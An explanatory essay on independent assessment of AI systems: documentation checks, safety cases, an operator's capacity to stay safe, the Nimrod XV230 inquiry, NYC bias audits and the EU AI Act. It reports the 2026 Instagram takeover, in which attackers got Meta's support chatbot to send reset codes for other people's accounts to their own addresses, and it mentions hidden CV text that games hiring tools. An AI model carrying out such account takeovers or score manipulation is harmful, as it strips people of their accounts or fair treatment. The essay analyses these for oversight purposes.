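# Independent assessment of AI systems: whether a system is safe now and whether its operator can keep it safe

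## Three questions an outside assessor can ask

An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an examination of the system, or of the organisation that runs it, by an outside person or body with no stake in the result. Governments, research groups and private firms carry out such assessments. The practice comes from older industries, where outside accountants check company books and laboratories test consumer products. The operator is the organisation responsible for keeping the AI system safe, whether it developed the system, deploys it, or both.

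The operator knows more about its system than anyone else and has the most to gain from declaring it safe. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside audits of frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable of their time. They write that a company's own statements rest on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders free of conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to judge the risk. Even a separate company has a stake in the result if it depends on the operator for its next contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, to work on standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and to observe cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and developers.

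An assessor with both independence and access still has to decide what to find out. At least three questions are open to them:

- Are the required documents and procedures in place, and do staff follow them? An assessor answers this with a documentation check.
- Is this version of the system safe enough in this use? This concerns achieved safety, meaning how safe a given version is, in a stated use and environment, at the time of the assessment.
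- Will the operator notice and correct a loss of safety in time? This concerns the operator's capacity to remain safe: its ability to foresee, notice and correct a loss of safety before serious harm follows.

This division has no settled name or founding text, and others divide the subject differently. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, sorts outside assessments by whether the outsider confirms the developer's own work, tests the model by other methods, or contributes expertise the developer lacks. These categories are sensible for planning an assessment but less helpful to someone who has the finished assessment and wants to know what they can conclude from it.

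### One agent, examined three ways

A telephone company might use an AI agent to manage customer accounts. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so it can act as well as answer. The company's agent reads a customer's message, looks up the account, and can change an address, issue a refund or reset a password. Its worst everyday failure is giving someone access to another person's account.

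For a documentation check, the assessor asks for the risk register, the test records, the incident procedure and the list of people who may approve a change. They might pick twenty recent changes and check that someone on the list signed each one. This is cheap and repeatable, and it catches real problems, such as a missing incident procedure. A company without one will probably not devise a good one during an incident. But the Frontier Model Forum concedes that reviews based on a developer's documents have limits. Documentation describes the intended design, and the system in operation may differ from it.

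To judge achieved safety, the assessor has to test the agent by posing as honest customers, confused customers and thieves, and counting how often it does harm. A few hundred conversations without harm reveal little about rare failures. Suppose the company will tolerate one harmful failure in 10,000 uses. If 30,000 realistic and independent attempts produce no failures, the assessor can say with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 10,000.

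The operator may present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe its usual parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For the telephone company, the claim could be that the agent gives accounts to strangers less than once in 10,000 uses, and the evidence could be the 30,000 attempts. The argument deserves the most scrutiny, because in it the operator has to explain why invented thieves resemble real ones. Frontier developers have also begun to write safety cases for their models.

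To judge whether an operator can keep an agent safe, the assessor examines the people and arrangements around it. Together these make up the safety management system, which is the roles, processes and resources an organisation uses to control risk throughout an AI system's life. The assessor wants to know how these arrangements would work in practice, though some companies treat them as paperwork. For example, the assessor might ask who would notice if the agent began giving away accounts on a Saturday, how soon they would notice, and whether they could switch it off without a vice-president's permission.

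*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) offers a useful way to organise such questions. It draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who pioneered the study of safety in software-heavy systems. On this account, anyone or anything that controls a process must meet four conditions: it must have a goal that includes the safety limits it has to enforce, be able to act on the process, be able to observe the process's state, and have an adequate model of how the process behaves. Dobbe applies these conditions to AI systems and the people working with them, but they fit the telephone company's staff equally well if we treat the agent as the process under control. A team may have a clear goal and an off switch but still fail to observe what the agent is doing, because nobody collects complaints about stolen accounts. Or the staff may receive the complaints but misread them,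 because they wrongly believe that the agent cannot reset a password without a check.

Assessing whether an operator can keep a system safe takes different evidence from assessing whether the system is safe now. In principle, both could be assessed together as the safety of one larger system, since Dobbe treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of technology, people and institutions. In practice, an assessor can run 30,000 conversations with today's agent but can't yet test the agent that will be running next March, so they have to examine the organisation that will be in charge of it.

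### How the answers come apart

A good answer to one question is weak evidence of good answers to the others, since organisations that are careful in one area tend to be careful in others. But it is easy to describe operators that would have a good answer to one question and a poor answer to another.

The telephone company might have every form signed and still run an unsafe agent, because the test plan everybody approved covered only polite customers. A small start-up might have a well-built agent but almost no paperwork. It would fail a documentation check, perhaps rightly, even though its customers would be safe for now.

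An operator might move the engineers who built an agent to another project after it does well in rigorous testing. The agent is still as safe as the assessor found it to be, but nobody is left who would recognise the first sign of trouble. Other operators have a mediocre agent but supervise it very well. They cap refunds at a small sum, read a sample of conversations daily and undo mistakes within the hour. Such an agent may do less damage over a year than a better one that nobody watches, though this does not excuse releasing an agent with known faults.

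The hardest mismatch for an outsider to spot is between an operator's procedures and its capacity, because the written procedures partly describe that capacity. For example, an incident procedure may name an on-call engineer and give a telephone number, and an assessor may accept this as proof that someone will respond. The assessor can call the number to check whether anyone answers.

### The Instagram account-recovery tool

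A real case from 2026 resembles the imaginary one. In March, Meta (2026) announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could carry out a "growing set of requests", including password resets, first on Facebook and later on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people locked out of their accounts, in selected cases in the United States and Canada, and planned to extend this to more countries and kinds of access problem.

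Attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's chatbot to send a code for someone else's account to an address they controlled (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI*). The attack worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, an extra login step that many users never switch on. The filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later, and puts the number of people affected at 20,225. That figure is probably too high, because Meta's lawyer said the rightful owners may have made some of the password resets it includes (SecurityWeek, *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse*).

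Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the Attorney General of Nebraska, states that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". According to Meta, a separate piece of code failed to check that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. If so, an assessor who tested only the chatbot's conversation might have passed the tool even though customers could lose their accounts. To find the fault, the assessor would have had to request a reset as a thief would and check whose inbox received the link.

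Meta seems much better at correcting problems than at noticing them, which shows that the two halves of the capacity to remain safe can differ a great deal within one company. It took 44 days to discover the problem but, by its own account, disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links that same day. It then required a security check on the affected accounts and began reviewing similar recovery tools on its other platforms. Whittaker cites press reports that takeovers were continuing in early June, so the correction may have been less complete than Meta suggests in its letter. Meta does not explain in the letter how it noticed the bug, or whether the bug was present at launch or introduced later. It also does not mention any outside assessment of the tool, so the case cannot show what an assessor missed.

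### Why a test result is a snapshot

Engineers in older fields could rely more on testing the finished product. Lee and colleagues contrast AI with aircraft software, which its makers freeze after certification, so the evidence largely stays valid until the next design change. AI systems keep changing after an assessment, because developers retrain and fine-tune models and connect them to new tools. A company that builds on another company's model may not control these changes, since the supplier can replace the model without notice. The telephone company's agent, for example, could change over a weekend without the company doing anything.

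Developers also discover what a model can do after training it, rather than specifying its abilities in advance. Some abilities come to light only after release, when many more people use the model, including some who try to misuse it. An unchanged system can also become less safe when outside researchers find new ways to draw out its abilities or get round its safeguards. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in 2024 by the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), recommends fresh tests when this happens, as well as after major updates and new tools.

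An operator's practices can also change. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's finding that systems tend to drift toward higher risk, and that defences wear away especially where pressure to cut costs dominates. At the telephone company, staff might read 500 conversations a week, then 100, then none, because they haven't found anything bad lately. The risk would rise even though the software hadn't changed. Rasmussen thought such drift was predictable and therefore manageable, but someone has to be responsible for managing it.

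For these reasons the AI Security Institute called an independent evaluation a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considered the science too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. Its testing has grown considerably since 2024, but the official caution remains. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a later announcement of the institute's report on trends in frontier AI, presents the results as findings from controlled tests and states that they do not assess current real-world risk. The accompanying *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes "continuous evaluation", with tests before and after deployment. Repeated testing is better than a single test, but each test has the same limits.

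A snapshot can also be wrong about the system at the time of testing. Evaluators have to draw out a model's abilities, and in 2024 the institute admitted that it could not claim to draw out as much as a determined user might. In July 2026 it warned that lower-budget tests may understate what new models can do in cyberattacks, as reported in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). When a result is reassuring, readers should ask how much the assessor spent looking for dangerous abilities.

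When an operator changes its system often, there is hardly time for the obvious remedy of testing again after every change. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2024 that even its lightest, automated tier of testing took one to two weeks from start to report, and that the tests alone took several weeks in its deepest tier. Those figures are for frontier models, and a customer-service agent should be quicker to test. Still, an operator that ships 50 changes a year ships one about every seven days, so an outside assessor working at the institute's pace would deliver most of its reports on versions that the operator had already replaced.

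A more modest remedy is to state when a result expires. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want every audit finding to state its validity conditions and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. These are the conditions, such as a model version or a set of permitted tools, under which the finding holds. For the telephone company, they might include the model version, the refund limit, the languages on offer and the rule that only the account's registered address can receive a reset link.

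This improves on an undated certificate. It works best for changes that the operator makes knowingly, since anybody can check a version number. A new trick circulating among thieves breaks the test's assumptions just as thoroughly without changing the version number, and the operator will usually have to be the one who notices it.

### Two operators with the same test result

An invented example shows how much noticing bad changes quickly can matter. Two operators run account agents, and each agent starts the year at 1 harmful failure per 10,000 uses. Each operator ships 50 changes a year, of which 48 are harmless and 2 raise the failure rate tenfold, to 10 per 10,000, until the operator reverses them. The slow operator takes 60 days to reverse a bad change, and the quick one takes 2 days. Customers use the agents evenly through the year, and the two bad periods do not overlap.

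| | Slow operator | Quick operator |
|---|---|---|
| Days to reverse a bad change | 60 | 2 |
| Days in the year at 10 per 10,000 | 120 | 4 |
| Days in the year at 1 per 10,000 | 245 | 361 |
| Average harmful failures per 10,000 uses | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Harmful failures in a million uses | about 396 | about 110 |

The slow operator's average is (120 × 10 + 245 × 1) / 365, or about 4.0. The quick operator's is (4 × 10 + 361 × 1) / 365, or about 1.1. More generally, if a system starts at rate *r*, and *b* bad changes a year each multiply the rate by *m* for *d* days, the yearly average is

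*r* × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *b* × *d* / 365].

An assessor who tested both agents on the first day could not have told the operators apart, however large the test, because the two rates were identical that day. A second test a year later might not help either. On a randomly chosen day, the slow operator's agent has a 120/365 chance of being in a bad period, or about one in three, so about two times out of three the assessor would again find both agents at 1 per 10,000.

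The formula uses only the product of *b* and *d*, so an operator that reverses bad changes slowly can compensate by making fewer of them. To match the quick operator while still taking 60 days to reverse a bad change, the slow one would have to cut its bad changes from two a year to one every fifteen years, or from 1 change in 25 to 1 in 750. I doubt many software teams could promise this, though an operator that releases changes rarely and tests them heavily would get partway there.

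The example's most serious simplification is that it treats all failures as equally harmful and spreads them over time. If one of the bad changes let a thief copy the whole customer database, the harm would be complete in an afternoon, and reversing the change in 2 days would be little better than reversing it in 60. The operator has to prevent irreversible harm in advance by checking changes before release, limiting what the agent can reach, and being willing to leave some tools unconnected.

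The assumption of even use is also generous, because attackers crowd in once they learn of a weakness. SecurityWeek reports that in the Instagram case some attackers shared videos and instructions. Where word spreads gradually, more damage happens in the later days of a bad period than in the early ones, and the gap between the two operators is wider than the table suggests. Switching off an account-recovery agent also strands customers who are locked out, and restoring an earlier version does not return a stolen account, but the arithmetic treats reversal as harmless and complete. It also ignores any loss of safety that begins outside the company, where there is no change to reverse.

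The example also gives the figures of 60 days and 2 days, but a real assessor has to estimate them from past incidents or from drills in which someone plants a fault to see whether anyone notices. Past incidents can mislead, because an operator with few recorded incidents may have had few failures or may have noticed few.

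## How an approved safety case missed the fault in the Nimrod aircraft

Thirty years of successful flying had reassured almost everyone who worked on the Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. The crew could not reach the fire, the aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died. About eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the fleet, and an independent adviser had approved the manufacturer's part of it.

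Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry into the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His central finding was that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss (executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

### A hot duct beside the fuel

The fire began in a bay in the lower part of the aircraft, where fuel met a duct carrying hot air. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but he was less sure how the fuel got there. He thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source, followed by a leaking coupling. Enemy forces had cut short the examination of the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

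BAE Systems, the manufacturer, responded to Haddon-Cave's findings by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). That is fair about the source of the fuel, but the bay was dangerous whichever source was to blame. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the pipes were at 400 degrees and the bay had no automatic fire suppression.

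The danger had built up in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected another hot-air system to it in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. BAE Systems, which the ministry hired to look for flaws in the design, had inherited the business of the two companies that introduced them.

### What each organisation did

Work on the safety case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology firm, acted as independent adviser.

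Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". These groups overlapped, and the duct, which the safety case listed as Hazard H73, was in both. Many of the open entries had only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately kept the scale of these gaps from its customer and gave the impression that it had finished the job.

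The ministry's team missed the gaps, which it could have found by reading the reports carefully. It had handed the project to a relatively junior person with little supervision, failed to follow its own safety management plan, and never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case. After accepting BAE's work, the team dealt with the outstanding risks itself and classed the duct hazard as "Tolerable".

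QinetiQ was a separate company from the manufacturer, BAE, and could have read its reports. It never clarified its role as adviser, and it sent somebody poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting. It later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that QinetiQ's task manager was personally criticised for signing off reports, or approving their signing off, without reading them. QinetiQ seems to have approved the work based on little more than BAE's presentation of it as complete.

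One more chance to find the fault came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, about four months before the safety case was finished. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. His own Review is more damaging to the ministry, because it reports that the ministry's team was the last to look at the duct and decided the risk was acceptable.

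### A wrong judgement, an empty check and a weakened organisation

The people involved widely and wrongly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for so long, and the safety case came to record what they already believed. A long service record is evidence of safety, but conditions had changed over the course of this one. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about half as old as the aircraft, and the RAF had begun to fly the fleet much harder in the late 1990s. The record was also worse than people remembered. Haddon-Cave noted that fuel had leaked in the 1970s and 1980s, and that engineers had come to regard this as normal.

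The check on the safety case failed in a different way. At best, the people at the handover meetings were checking whether BAE had finished a contract, and they got even that wrong. Opening the reports and counting the open hazards would have shown them that the work was unfinished. Nobody carried out a careful check of the documentation, so the Nimrod is a poor example of such a check missing a dangerous fault.

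Anyone who checked the documents carefully in 2004 would have found Hazard H73 unresolved and sent it back to the engineers. After the ministry's team marked it "Tolerable", the same check might well have passed it, because every box was now filled in. Someone who understood fuel systems would have had to ask whether that rating was right.

The organisation responsible for the fleet was also losing its ability to keep an old aircraft safe. In the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave lists a 3% budget cut between 2000 and 2003 and an assumed efficiency saving of 3% a year until 2004. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported equipment in service, also had a target of cutting its costs by 20% over about five years. Meanwhile the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, let full airworthiness audits lapse, and removed a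 tier of senior officers from the chain of responsibility for airworthiness. The leader of the Nimrod team, who had worked under that tier, said he felt "abandoned" when it went.

The RAF had received a warning about this before most of the cuts began. In 1997 two of its senior officers commissioned an independent review of how it managed the Nimrod's airworthiness. The reviewers worked for the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety, so they were independent of the Nimrod fleet but not of the RAF. They reported in July 1998 that manning was low, experience was declining, and resources were shrinking while demands held steady or grew. They called for "highly attentive management". Their concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The Inspectorate disappeared in the reorganisation that followed.

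Eight years before the fire, one assessment did examine whether the operator could keep the aircraft safe, and its warning of overstretch looks wise in hindsight. But staff in almost any shrinking organisation will complain of overstretch, and nobody could tell from such a warning which duct to inspect. The officials who wanted firmer evidence were partly right, but they should have looked for it. In the same chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes two gaps that would have been specific enough to act on: the service did not monitor the trend in fuel leaks or analyse past failures of the ducts.

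He concluded that the cuts and reorganisation were a significant cause of the loss and partly explained the team's failures, but did not excuse them. This is plausible but harder to establish than the failings in the safety case. The ministry's budget does not explain why BAE misled its customer or why QinetiQ left the reports unread. A well-funded team might also have believed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

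### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when properly used. But he objected that military safety cases had become long, obscure documents, written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft and stored where the people flying it could not find them. None of the operators or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had helped write the Nimrod safety case, and very few knew it existed.

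Haddon-Cave repeated his recommendations on safety cases in the 2017 speech:

- The ministry should have one short "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, kept up throughout its life and backed by a single risk register.
- The armed services and their regulator should write it themselves instead of outsourcing it to industry.
- Front-line operators and maintainers should have a major role in writing it and keeping it current.
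- It should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents.

The ministry's standard defined a safety case, in the usual way, as an argument that a system is safe for a given use. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" instead because he thought this definition encouraged authors to start from the conclusion that the system was safe and collect support for it. He defined a risk case as reasonable confirmation that the operator has reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable. He also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety specialists at the University of York, that authors should argue that the risks are under control and point out where they are not.

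The history of Hazard H73 suggests that this good advice is not enough. The ministry's team was already working in-house and, at least on paper, managing a risk when it classed the duct as tolerable. Involving the engineers at Kinloss looks like the more valuable change, because they knew how the aircraft behaved in service and had the most reason to care.

Haddon-Cave wanted to rebuild military airworthiness on four principles: independence, leadership, people and simplicity. He recommended an independent airworthiness authority to control the new regime, and he wanted the ministry to repair its relationships with BAE and QinetiQ.

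Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own each risk case, but a regulator that owns a risk case is poorly placed to criticise it. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the Review, has since separated these roles. Under its manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, a senior officer responsible for operating the aircraft makes the safety argument, an independent examiner assesses it, and the Authority reviews the result. The examiner must be free of undue commercial pressure and of pressure from peers or rank, which matters in an armed service because the examiner may be junior to the officer whose argument is being assessed. Those responsible for the safety case may still choose the examiner, who can come from another part of the services.

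The Authority also kept the name "safety case", and its example of a top-level claim is still that the aircraft is "acceptably safe" for a given operation and environment. But it wants officers to report on a safety case every year while the aircraft is in service. They have to say whether actual use has departed from the intended use, whether safety reports support or undermine the assumed strength of the controls, and how they know that old evidence still applies. Those questions would have been difficult for the Nimrod team to answer, because it was supporting an ageing aircraft in more demanding use than before.

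### Whether the Nimrod was a freak

An unusual number of people failed at once in the Nimrod case, and one company misled another organisation on purpose. The case still has lessons for others, because the same weakness in the checking had appeared before in an industry with different equipment and regulators.

Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London reported in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began. As Haddon-Cave recounts, a former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Other witnesses criticised companies for hiring consultants to write their safety cases and leaving out their own employees.

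Two disasters in the oil industry in 2005 led to similar findings. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, an inquiry panel concluded that the company's audits of its American refineries focused on whether the legally required management systems were in place, and that BP did not appear to use the audits to find out whether those systems were keeping the refineries safe. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that audits had checked that a system existed, but not whether staff used it or whether it worked.

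These cases show that the problem extends beyond one aircraft or one ministry, but they can't show how common it is. Inquiries follow accidents, so nobody holds one when an audit leads a company to replace a corroded pipe in time. Investigators also know which hazard caused the accident, whereas the auditor had a list of hundreds and didn't know which would matter.

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) offers one explanation for the pattern. It distinguishes between two things that organisations easily confuse. "Safety work" is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as writing risk assessments and holding audits. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance, and that organisations often do it for reasons besides making operations safer. Safety work may still prevent injuries, but an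 organisation can do a lot of it without knowing whether it does.

The Nimrod safety case fits this description. According to The Independent's report on the Review, BAE's chief airworthiness engineer hoped that the project would improve his standing and bring the company new business. The leader of the ministry's team cared more about announcing the first safety review of an old aircraft than about whether its contents were right. Both men could get what they wanted from impressive reports delivered on time, whether or not anyone had dealt with the duct.

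Rae and Provan's argument is theoretical, but they have also studied safety professionals at work. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), by Provan, Rae and Dekker, found that these staff concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social activities, and found physical safety work organisationally difficult to do. They often could not state the objective of a task they were doing, and when their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, the managers' aims took priority. An ethnography cannot show how common this is across industries, but this one suggests that safety staff can gradually become occupied with paperwork even when nobody is as careless or dishonest as the people in the Nimrod case.

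### Why an assessor still needs the paperwork

Haddon-Cave quoted a naval officer's remark that "safety is delivered by people, not paper". The remark is a useful corrective for an organisation that treats paperwork as if it delivered safety, but it doesn't justify giving up records. An outsider can't check an unrecorded conversation, and the people who took part may remember it differently or have moved on. XV230 entered service in 1969, and nobody could have maintained it for 37 years from its designers' memories.

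Records also make it possible to hold people accountable for their decisions. Most of XV230's wreckage was gone by the time Haddon-Cave began his review, but he could still see from the hazard entries which risks BAE had left open. He could also establish that the ministry's team had classed the duct as tolerable and that QinetiQ had signed. He could quote the dismissal of the 1998 warning because people had taken and kept notes of the meeting.

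Because BAE kept a list of hazards, the ministry and QinetiQ could have caught the omission with an afternoon's reading, two years before the fire. Without the list, BAE's managers could have said in 2004 that everything was under control, and even a careful reader could not have contradicted them.

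## What three laws ask an AI auditor to check

QinetiQ never clarified its role as independent adviser on the Nimrod. Legislators can prevent such confusion by specifying who must hire an auditor and what the auditor must examine. New York City has done this for hiring software, the European Union for many uses of AI, and Illinois for frontier developers. The auditor's job varies so much between these laws that "independently audited" means little unless the reader knows which law applied.

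### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers software that scores, ranks or classifies job applicants and weighs heavily in the employer's decision. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, sets out the duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may use covered software only if the software has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

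The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is the share of its applicants that the tool selected, divided by the share selected in the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the overall median. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

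American employment law conventionally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so this tool would deserve a closer look. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The ratio also doesn't reflect sample size. Selecting 3 out of 10 women and 4 out of 10 men gives 0.75, the same as selecting 3,000 and 4,000 out of 10,000 each, although one more woman would have closed the gap in the small sample. A tool that picked people at random would score close to a perfect 1.0 in a large sample but would be useless for finding good employees. The audit doesn't cover age or disability.

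The city also lets an employer pool its data with data from other employers that use the same vendor's tool, which can hide a problem altogether. In this invented example, women do badly at both employers, but the pooled figure looks almost perfect.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 250 of 500 (50%) | 280 of 800 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 50 of 500 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 0.70 |
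| Both together | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 294 of 1,000 (29.4%) | 0.98 |

Most of the women applied to Employer A, which selects a far larger share of its applicants. That raises their overall selection rate enough to cancel out the disadvantage they face at each employer.

If unfair rejection counts as a harm, the bias audit measures one narrow aspect of the tool's current safety, but not the employer's ability to keep it safe. An update in March could make the tool much worse, and nobody would have to recalculate the ratios until the next yearly audit.

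Even within this narrow job, the auditor has to decide a lot alone, because the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who analysed 44 published audit reports, note that some of the auditors who do this work have argued that the audit is not a holistic evaluation of a hiring tool.

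### Who publishes an audit

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for these audits as a job applicant would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its profiles on two job sites. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report and 12 had posted a notice.

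The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may have been right, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and only one need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law or falls outside it, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

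The audits that employers did publish were mostly favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues could not establish why, but they had reason to suspect that employers were withholding unfavorable audits. In a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers may have a financial reason to withhold a low ratio, because it is useful evidence for anyone suing them, and a lawsuit can cost much more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The high ratios may also reflect the sample, which came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates and may use better tools than most.

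The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" (law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 among the same 32 companies. It also reports that the city, which relied on complaints to find violations, received only two in two years. The low number is unsurprising because most applicants don't know whether software ranked them.

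### High-risk systems in the European Union

In Europe, the same hiring tool is subject to much broader requirements but doesn't need an outside auditor. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as hiring, credit scoring, education or biometrics, or if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must manage its risks and the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level, with the details left to technical standards.

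Most uses on the list, including hiring, go through the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. The provider checks its own quality management system, which is close to what safety engineers call a safety management system. It also compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration and can sell the system. The procedure gives some attention to all three questions, but the provider answers them all itself.

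Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main exception on the list. Their provider must have a notified body assess them under Annex VII, unless the provider has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. In that case, it may choose internal control instead. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

A notified body has the power to judge achieved safety from its own evidence. It reads the technical documentation and can get access to the training and test data. It may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests, and if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself. If every other reasonable means has failed, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model and its parameters.

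The notified body also approves the quality management system, which must cover testing, changes to the system, incident reporting and who is accountable for what. It then carries out periodic audits and can visit the places where the provider designs and tests the system. This gives it a better opportunity than any auditor in New York or Illinois has to examine whether the provider can keep the system safe. Notified bodies may not use this opportunity fully, since they could read the incident procedure without checking who would respond to an incident. A certificate for a system on the list can last up to four years, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

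Whichever procedure applies, the provider must write a plan for monitoring the system after it goes on sale, collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days.

A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A company would need one if it extended its hiring tool to deciding whom to dismiss, but not if the tool kept learning from new applicants within limits the company had set out in advance. Under the stricter rules of Annex VII, providers must tell the notified body about any intended change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether a new assessment is necessary.

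These rules apply only when the provider changes something. If applicants discover that hidden text in a CV raises their scores, only the provider's monitoring could detect the problem. For most listed uses, no outsider has to check beforehand that this monitoring works.

The duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of how well they protect people. An amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The date for the listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

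### External evaluators for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require them to bring in outside evaluators. The commitment to do so comes from the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

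While the Code was still in draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a developer had searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. They pointed out that small European firms building on a large company's model usually have to accept its terms or not use the model, so they can't demand evidence of their own.

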